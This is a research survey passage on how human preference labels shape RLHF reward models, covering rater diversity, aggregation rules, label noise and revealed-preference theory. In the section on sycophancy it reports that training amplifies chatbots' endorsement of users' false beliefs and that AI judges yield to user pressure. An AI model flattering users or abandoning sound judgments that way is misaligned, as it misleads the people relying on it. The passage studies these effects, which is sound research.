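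PRISM, also from 2023, covers a wider range of conversations and links each rating to a profile of the rater. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), PRISM's designers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online panel for paid research. They matched samples of 300 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Participants first described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompts and scored answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which produced 68,371 ratings. The designers told the models to keep answers under 50 words, partly to limit the effect of length.

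*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared answers that the same participant had scored for the same prompt. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher out of 100, the largest effect of the 12 features measured.

Participants' profiles were less closely related to their ratings than one might expect. Those who said that a quality such as factuality or safety was especially important to them gave hardly any extra weight to countable signs of it, such as numbers and names for factuality. But they favored models that other participants had rated highly on that quality, so their stated priorities were somewhat related to their ratings. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones.

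Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment because they thought varied raters were not enough if the answers were all alike. They looked at two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on physical and economic security) to self-expression. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

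To build the dataset, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four such answers. Their choices produced 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English. A data-labeling platform hired the raters at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At least ten raters judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

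To test whether the wider choice of answers helps, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge always pick the answer closer to a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers moved little toward that value, while those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers beat the original model on it about 70 to 90% of the time. Because no humans made the choices, the experiment shows what models can learn from such answers, not what people want.

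Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, point out that DICES and PRISM weren't built by systematically seeking out cases on which people disagree. So they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150, mostly from the middle of that range. One hundred Prolific participants in the United States scored the harm of every selected request from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children). Scores generally rose with the intended level of harm (correlation 0.59), and people disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the range. Because participants judged requests, not answers, their scores are more useful for deciding when a chatbot should refuse than for choosing between two replies.

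### What 1,500 people asked for

PRISM's participants wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorted these answers by the values they mention. Of the answers, 49% mentioned truthfulness. The next most common values were kindness, usefulness and politeness, each mentioned in 22 or 23%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness just used a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who wrote more differed on what truthfulness requires. Some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned science or fact-checking. Still others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

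Some of these ideas fit together well, though the paper calls them potentially incompatible. An answer can cite its sources and present several views, for example. The ideas conflict when one user trusts the experts and another distrusts them. One participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. The paper gives no counts for the different meanings, so the 49% could reflect broad agreement with a few dissenters or a much deeper split.

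People disagreed about other qualities. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behavior, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it, while the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% did not. Some participants attached conditions that a choice between two answers can't record, such as that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

These percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted short texts, and two people who independently sorted a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). They also depend on what participants thought to mention, and the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still don't want falsehoods. The stated preferences seem fairly stable, though. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 returning participants what they had written, and 92% agreed that it still described their preferences,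 although it is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself.

People can still pick answers that don't match what they ask for. The researchers checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most errors. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

### Training on one group's feedback

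Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether differences between groups carry over into a trained model (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person used a five-point scale to rate five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering so that participants would see some bad ones.

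Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives 27% more than liberals. These figures come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than scores. A 44% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of a high rating to 59%, and an 18% decrease would lower it to 45%. Ali and colleagues found no significant difference for most of the pairs of rated quality and rater trait they list, such as toxicity and age.

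They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6 points.

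These results are consistent with the ratings. Training on ratings from a group that finds the answers less toxic discourages toxicity less, and a model trained on ratings from a group that sees more emotional awareness in the same answers may learn to show less of it. But GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard, so the experiment shows that the models differ by that standard, not which model each group would prefer. To show that, members of the groups would have to rate the trained models.

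Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale and the way they combined conflicting ratings. The table gives the resulting change in toxicity compared with the untrained model.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −24.2 points |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −22.5 points |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings removed | −19.8 points |
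| Five-point scale, ratings averaged | −22.9 points |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −15.8 points |
| Five-point scale, one rater per answer | −14.6 points |
| Five-point scale, only answers with full agreement | −3.9 points |

Switching from a two-point rating scale to a five-point scale made slightly more difference (4.4 points) than switching from men's ratings to women's. The choice between majority voting and keeping every rating made more difference than either.

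Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that developers should preserve it. But the amount of data may explain part of the result. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while combining them leaves at most one for each of the 1,761 answers. Raters agreed fully on only about 15% of the answers, or roughly 260. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer and hides who disagreed, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may therefore do worse because it discards the strength of people's ratings, rather than because it ignores minority views.

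### How much group membership explains

A difference between groups can change which answer wins and still be little help in predicting any one person's choice. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men choose the letter to the landlord. The letter would win in a pool of women, and the lease warning would win in a pool of men. But two women picked at random would disagree 48% of the time, compared with 52% for a woman and a man. In a pool with equal numbers of each, gender would explain only 4% of the variance in the choices.

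In PluriHarms, too, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. People who used social media more or had more experience of toxic behavior online gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no significant effect on their own.

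Li and colleagues reply that the 2.3% looks small partly because the requests vary so much in harmfulness, so differences between raters account for a smaller share of the variance. That is true, but the figure could also be too high, because the study's 15,000 ratings came from only 100 people. Thirteen randomly assigned traits would, on average, explain about 13% of the variance in 100 people's average scores, so chance could account for some of the apparent effect.

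Ali and colleagues also measured how much raters within the same group agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 for liberals, conservatives, White participants and Black participants. If gender or politics were the main source of disagreement, people in the same group should have agreed much more.

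People within a country also differ in the answers they prefer. For a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people to represent the five Community Alignment countries by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the answers were chosen so that one leaned toward a value, one toward its opposite and one toward neither. In every country, people's average choices covered all four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. The English answers of 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of people's scores.

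Part of that spread must be chance. Each person saw only about seven requests per dimension, assuming the requests were split equally between the two. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would have an average more than 0.15 from the middle about a third of the time. Comparing the averages from two halves of each person's choices would show how much of the variation is consistent.

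The open-ended PRISM answers contain some larger group differences. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for a kind or friendly AI. People with a graduate or professional degree were 10.7 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans were 13.3 points less likely. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* presents these differences as exploratory because the researchers had no prior hypotheses and tested many traits and values. Even if they are real, many people in each group made the same request.

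A stricter test is whether a profile helps predict choices a model hasn't seen. Chen and colleagues started with a model that ignored who was rating and put two PRISM answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. They then added different kinds of information.

| Information added | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 points |
| Stated importance of seven qualities | −0.23 points |
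| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 points |
| The person's requests for shorter or longer answers, and similar feedback | +0.13 points |
| A better prediction method with no personal information | +1.11 points |

Demographics made the predictions worse because the model learned patterns among the people in its training data that didn't hold for others. Chen and colleagues still found lasting individual differences, especially in how much people rewarded length. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would favor the shorter answer when other features are equal, but six conversations are too few to identify them.

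Kirk and colleagues tested personalized models with the people they were tailored to. The 530 returning PRISM participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model. The second had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant. Participants picked the personally adjusted model's first answer as their favorite 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on pooled ratings, 22.0% for the standard model and 17.7% for the model with the description.

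Most of the gain came from training on the pooled ratings. After full conversations, the personal adjustment added only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Models given written descriptions of the person did worse than models with no personalization, but they also wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of the gap. Models given only demographic descriptions averaged 52 points, compared with 59 for those whose descriptions also summarized the person's past preferences.

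Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's demographics, written statements and real conversations. It reproduced the overall standing of the four models almost perfectly (correlation 0.99), but it named the individual's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own scores and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

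PluriHarms gives the best evidence that knowing the individual helps predict their ratings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average scores instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning how strict a rater is overall. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that in PRISM, weights learned from a person's other ratings improved predictions of their scores but not of which answer they rated higher, the comparison RLHF depends on. Movva and colleagues, however, improved predictions of choices in Community Alignment by learning separate weights for each rater, which may be easier there because raters completed more conversations than in PRISM.

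Developers therefore can't use a person's demographic profile as a substitute for that person's own choices. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between people in the same group, and some comes from raters being inconsistent, as repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms suggest. Who is recruited still matters for close or contested pairs, where a modest difference between groups can decide which answer wins.

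### Who takes part and what they see

PRISM, PluriHarms and the study by Ali and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, so their participants were people who sign up for paid online research. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but the 1,396 included in Chen and colleagues' analysis lived in 35. They all had to know English, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that the sample covers little of the Global South. Only about a third of the original PRISM participants returned for PRISM-X, and those who did may be more interested in AI than the rest.

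The other datasets also don't represent everyone. PluriHarms covers only English speakers in the United States. Ali and colleagues' sample has too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities. Community Alignment covers more languages, but its balanced subset of 2,215 raters is balanced only on age, gender and ethnicity. Weighting can correct for too few members of a group, but not for differences between members who join a panel and those who never would.

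Even a perfectly representative pool of raters would judge only what the designers showed them. Ali and colleagues asked everyone about gender, and PRISM's participants saw answers of about 50 words. A tenant who would rather talk to the landlord in person can't express that preference by choosing between a letter and a lease warning.

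## What a reward model learns from mixed choices

After collecting the labels, a developer trains a reward model to give each answer a single score, fitting the scores to all the labels together. The model's input usually doesn't include who made each choice or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't part of that input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion she applied and her momentary mistakes. The scores combine all of these influences, and the usual training formula does so by a rule the developer may never have considered.

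### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the other answers. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The proof assumes that the developer compares all pairs equally often, has unlimited labels, and can give each answer any score.

Suppose the landlord question now has three answers. A is the letter alone, B is a letter that also mentions the termination clause, and C is the warning alone. Sixty percent of the raters rank A over B over C. The other 40% want the warning and rank B over C over A.

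| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Its scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, rather than 40%. Training converges only when the formula predicts the actual total number of wins for each answer, and with these raters the formula can't also match the win rate for every pair.

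B may be a sensible choice here, since every rater puts it first or second. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favors answers with broad support over answers that a narrower majority loves and others dislike. Critics of the Borda count say it rewards blandness.

The winner also depends on which pairs the developer collects. A wins if raters compare only A and B, or if they compare all three pairs but compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Adding near-duplicates has a similar effect. With three paraphrases of A in the pool, A's average win rate falls to 54% and B's to 52%, so A moves into first place even though no rater has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce many versions of one answer, so the number of versions in a dataset may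 be weak evidence of what people want.

Combining labels before training can also change the result. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this method as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule.

Raters who understood the system could exploit it. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would win. Paid raters seldom have a reason to do this, but people with a stake in a chatbot's behavior might.

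None of these rules accounts for how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model learns to give this information a lower score, although the majority could easily skip it and the poorer students badly need it. No method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. The scores do rank answers by average benefit if hidden context affects every answer independently and in the same way, as simple random error would. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others.

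Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can score one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

### How training amplifies a small lean

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how reinforcement learning amplifies a bias in the labels toward responses that agree with a user's false belief.

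Suppose a chatbot endorses a false belief in 30% of its answers before RLHF, and raters choose the endorsement over the correction 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the endorsement 0.2 higher than the correction. In the ideal case described earlier, where λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(0.2/λ). The chatbot then endorses the belief 34% of the time if λ is 1, and 76% of the time if λ is 0.1. In this ideal case, a chatbot that never endorses the belief before RLHF never does so afterward.

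Agreeing answers can win a majority of choices in most pairs without causing this. Suppose they win 55% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The reward model then scores agreeing answers slightly lower than corrections on average, and mild training makes the chatbot agree less.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic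 on prompts where the reward favored agreement and more truthful on the others.

This supports the second half of the explanation, the link from scores to behavior. It doesn't show that raters' bias produced the scores, because a reward model may also score a falsehood highly when it fails to detect the error. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They didn't test this, but it fits the Arena data, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions and answers that agree with the visitor have a large advantage.

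### Reversing labels on purpose

To test how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on these pairs and tested the models on pairs with the original labels.

The small model's reward margin, the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones, fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's fell by half when about 33% were. The small model's accuracy on the test labels dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

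Much of this follows from the training formula. If 90% of raters favor an answer, reversing 16% of labels at random lowers its share of the labels to 77%, and the score difference that fits them falls from 2.2 to 1.2. The same answer still wins, so accuracy stays about the same. The smaller difference is correct for noisier labels, but it weakens the reward relative to the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point.

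Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, with a model trained on the original labels as the judge. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, because the labels no longer contained any information about which answer was better. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so the picks would have seemed to improve steadily to a developer who watched only those scores.

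The effect of wrong labels depends heavily on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward margin nearly vanished, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The small model changed which answer it favored on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. The first result probably exaggerates the harm done by undecided raters, because Wu reversed every close pair, while raters who were guessing would reverse only about half.

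As more labels were reversed, scores followed length more closely. Their correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half reversed, it fell to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together near zero, but the rank correlation, which depends only on order, reached 0.39. Label noise can therefore strengthen a surface feature's influence even when raters don't favor it any more than before.

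Wu suggests that real datasets may be close to the point where the margin halves, because workers in the swapped-choice experiment matched Anthropic's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. But two people can disagree without either label being a mistake, and Wu's starting point already included whatever noise was in the dataset.

### The value or the feature that came with it

Even accurate labels can leave it unclear what a person cared about. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family physicians. A health assistant could conclude that the patient wants clear explanations or family physicians, because the past choices fit both.

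The benchmark creates this ambiguity deliberately. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user made between AI products. The user always picks the option that pairs a particular value with a particular shallow feature. For example, the user might always pick a product that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then predicts the user's choice when the pairings are swapped, so the product that avoids harm now uses informal language.

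Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, predictions followed the deeper value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, where guessing would give 50%. Every model scored below 50%, and more examples didn't help. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate ranged from 51% for tradition to well below 30% for some other values.

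The models made no logical error, because the past choices supported both predictions equally. In those choices the value and the feature always occurred together, whereas real choices usually include some cases where they don't. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could recognize the values in the options, but this doesn't show how people would predict the swapped choices. The models read the choices in a prompt, and nobody trained a reward model on them. The result is therefore evidence of a tendency in language models from 2024 and 2025. Because developers build reward models from language models, it is also evidence about what reward models learn, but only indirectly.

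More labels of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. A developer needs pairs for which the two explanations predict different choices, such as the rewritten answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to separate jargon from expertise.

### Scores with a spread

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In the landlord example, A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, even though everyone ranks B above C. Single scores can't reproduce this pattern, but a wide range for A and narrow ranges for B and C can come close.

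Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets gets no information about which criterion produced a label. The researchers tested whether each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) above a safe one, and measured how often it matched raters' helpfulness labels.

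| Labels and type of score | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, not from predicting the range alone. This scoring penalizes answers that look good by one criterion and bad by the other. It would also penalize answer A, which 60% of raters chose first, because raters disagree about it. In Anthropic's case, a developer who kept track of the criteria could train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them. Predicting a range is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion, for instance because raters interpreted the same instructions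 differently.

In their study of divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that the same kind of model, in its original form, matched only 53% of individual labels in MultiPref, compared with 66% for an ordinary reward model. They improved it by training on all the raters' labels, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. The new version matched 66% of labels and was better at picking out pairs that divided raters. It scored 0.62 on that task, where guessing would score 0.5 and ordinary reward models scored lower still.

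A score of 0.62 is still modest, but it was somewhat useful. Zhang and colleagues used a related model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores chatbots' answers. For 21 of these prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge favored compliance every time.

A wide range doesn't reveal whether raters disagree with one another or each of them wavers.

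### Separate terms for each rater

If the dataset records who gave each label, the formula can include something about the rater. One version, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes, adds a reliability term γ for each rater u:

$$P(u \text{ chooses A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_u(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A rater whose γ is near zero chooses almost at random, so her labels have little influence on the scores. This works well for careless raters. But someone who reliably prefers answers that most people reject also fits the shared scores badly, and the formula can count her consistent minority taste as unreliability.

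Raters also use scales differently. A strict rater might give two answers 40 and 30, while a generous one gives them 90 and 80. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusts for this by multiplying the reward model's score by one number and adding another, with a separate pair of numbers for each rater. Because most raters provide little data, the method pulls these numbers toward the average for all raters. For 1,394 PRISM participants, it reduced the typical error in predicted scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale.

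The adjustment didn't improve predictions of which answer a person would score higher. Accuracy was 68.3% with or without it, because multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant can't change their order. Part of the gain came from knowing how generous each rater is, since that part remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information.

Changing the order requires personal preferences. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates how much weight one person gives to each of several qualities. Someone who cares twice as much about brevity as about detail can then get a different winner from someone with the opposite weights. The method starts with equal weights and revises them with each comparison the person makes.

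Results for personalized reward models are uneven. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports average gains of 2.8% and 2.0% over the best earlier method, depending on model size. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding a user profile helped some methods but lowered a Bradley-Terry reward model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6%.

### Deciding between people

Knowing who gave each label can at least reveal opposing groups of raters that pooled data hides. If 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always reject it, each rater who compares A with B and then A with C will make the same choice about A both times. If every rater instead has a 60% chance of choosing A in each comparison, about 48% will choose it once and reject it once. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of people in a population,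 while one isn't.

A developer that knows about the camps still has to decide what to do about them. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that knowing each person's separate preferences doesn't determine how to combine them. A personalized chatbot avoids the problem when an answer affects only the user, but not when it affects others, as when a user asks for help harming someone.

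Which landlord answer wins depends on the rule for combining the rankings. Ordinary reward modeling picks B. Nash learning, which Halpern and colleagues describe, selects the mix of answers that holds up best against every alternative in direct comparisons. Here it would always give A. Choosing a random rater's favorite would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a version of this last rule gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. All three rules use the same raters and rankings, so the data can't determine which rule is right.

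These remedies also accept the labels as given. We can't use terms for each rater to learn which answer that rater would have chosen under different guidelines, and a model of one person's choices will reproduce the false claims that person believed. Shapira and colleagues derive a more direct correction for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. They don't test it on a chatbot, and it requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the endorsement.

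### Replacing the raters with AI judges

Labels from AI judges also combine several criteria. In the dataset UltraFeedback, an AI model scored answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a widely used version reduces the four scores to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 of these pairs with reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73% and 75% of pairs, but a model that scores only safety agreed on 45%. Many ordinary requests raise no safety issue, which would pull the safety model's figure toward 50% anyway. Even so, a developer who trains on the labels adopts their balance between helpfulness and safety.

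AI judges don't always stand by their choices either. Wu falsely told fifteen models that they had preferred the other answer, and six of them accepted the claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models first gave only a letter, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen. Six models rejected nearly all the false claims with or without reasons, so they can't have relied on their earlier reasons.

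Wu also reports that models accepted the false claim more often when their first preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against the human label, and a model can firmly disagree with a rater.

User pressure was the larger problem. The typical model usually gave up its choice once a user called the other answer much better. This matters less for AI feedback, where the judge labels training data without anyone arguing with it, than for uses where people discuss the verdict with the judge. But it suggests that a hint in the judge's prompt about which answer the developer likes could decide many labels.

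Developers could instead train a judge to predict how people's choices will split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the judge's target as the share of a population that would choose each answer, so a 60 to 40 split can be the correct verdict. Checking such a judge takes many human labels per pair. If 60% of people favor an answer, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with ten raters and about 10 with 100.

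## What "learning human preferences" can mean

A model that predicts people's choices has learned something about those people, but how much depends on how the choices relate to what they want. Researchers who write that a model is "learning human preferences" could mean any of three things.

| Reading | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reveal a ranking the rater already has | She ranks the answers before anyone asks and picks the one she ranks higher | She picks differently when an equivalent question comes in other words or another layout |
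| Choices are noisy evidence of what people want | Errors mostly cancel over many labels | An error pushes most raters the same way, so more labels don't remove it |
| Choices are judgments that people and a procedure produce together | Changing the instructions, the time or the question changes a fair share of the winners | The winners stay the same when the procedure changes |

### Revealed preference

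The idea that choices reveal preferences comes from economics. Economists used to explain a choice by the pleasure a person expected from it, but they had no accurate way to measure pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they gradually dropped this explanation, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what is now called revealed preference theory, which defines preference by choice alone, with no reference to the mind. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that "preference" in this theory is just a formal summary of the choice, rather than something the choice is derived from, as in older theories.

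Such a summary is possible only if the choices fit together. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y and reject X from another set that contains both. Sensible people break this rule. In the encyclopedia's example, Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket also holds an orange, she takes the apple. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

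A rater could violate the axiom just as sensibly. Suppose she picks the landlord letter over the lease warning. Later she sees the same two answers beside a rambling third one, which mentions that leaving early can cost two months' rent, and this time she picks the warning. Her choices violate the axiom only because she learned about the possible cost from the third answer.

Most RLHF datasets can't show such violations. If a rater sees each pair once and never sees it alongside a third answer, her choices can't violate the axiom. Circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) would also be a sign that she has no ranking, but they can appear only if she judges overlapping pairs. A lack of contradictions in such a dataset is therefore not evidence that its raters had rankings.

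Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, had already made the more basic objection that a person's choices can differ from their preferences. To say that a choice reveals a preference is to assume that an inner state lies behind the choice. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* presents Sen's argument as leaving open whether behavior expresses that state or serves some hidden purpose. A rater who picks an answer because she expects a checker to accept it has such a purpose.

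Sen wrote in 1977 that economists expect a single preference ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done, and actual choices (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). These can easily differ for a rater, who may enjoy the letter more, be better off with the warning, believe that a chatbot should ask a question first, and click on the letter because the guidelines favor finished text. A developer who trains on the click has to decide what it represents.

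Some economists, following Samuelson, define a preference as a pattern of choices rather than a mental state. On that definition, RLHF learns human preferences almost automatically. But the definition also counts a rater's obedience to her guidelines as a preference, along with any habit of clicking on the left. A developer who adopts it can't argue from the labels that users will be better off, or even more satisfied, with the answers raters chose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have not adopted this definition.

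### Good enough in bulk

The strongest case for RLHF treats each label as imperfect evidence of a preference ranking. Careless clicks, passing moods and half-formed opinions add noise, but this noise cancels out over tens of thousands of labels if it doesn't favor a particular direction. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting that Coyne applies to raters, supports this argument. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows.

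Results from the trained models support it too. People who had not contributed to InstructGPT's training preferred its answers to GPT-3's. Returning PRISM participants, who asked their own questions and followed no company guidelines, chose a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings more often than the standard one. These improvements did not require an agreed definition of a preference.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers of economics offer a further defense, arguing that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box. One holds that revealed preferences are real if explaining and predicting behavior requires them. By that standard, a reward model that predicts new choices well captures something real about people, regardless of the mental processes behind those choices.

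In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) oppose making preferences the basis of alignment. But they grant that learned scores can be reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or comfort against time.

The argument fails when errors tend to favor the same response. Suppose 60% of unhurried raters would choose the lease warning, but haste lowers the share to 45%. If 11 hurried raters judge the pair, a majority will still choose the warning about 37% of the time. With 1,001 hurried raters, the chance falls below 0.1%. Because each hurried rater is more likely to choose the other response, the jury theorem implies that collecting more labels makes the wrong result more likely.

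The training formula can't detect this, because it has to assume how choices relate to wants. The Bradley-Terry model is the two-answer case of a more general rule called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing c depends on its value U(c) to the person:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

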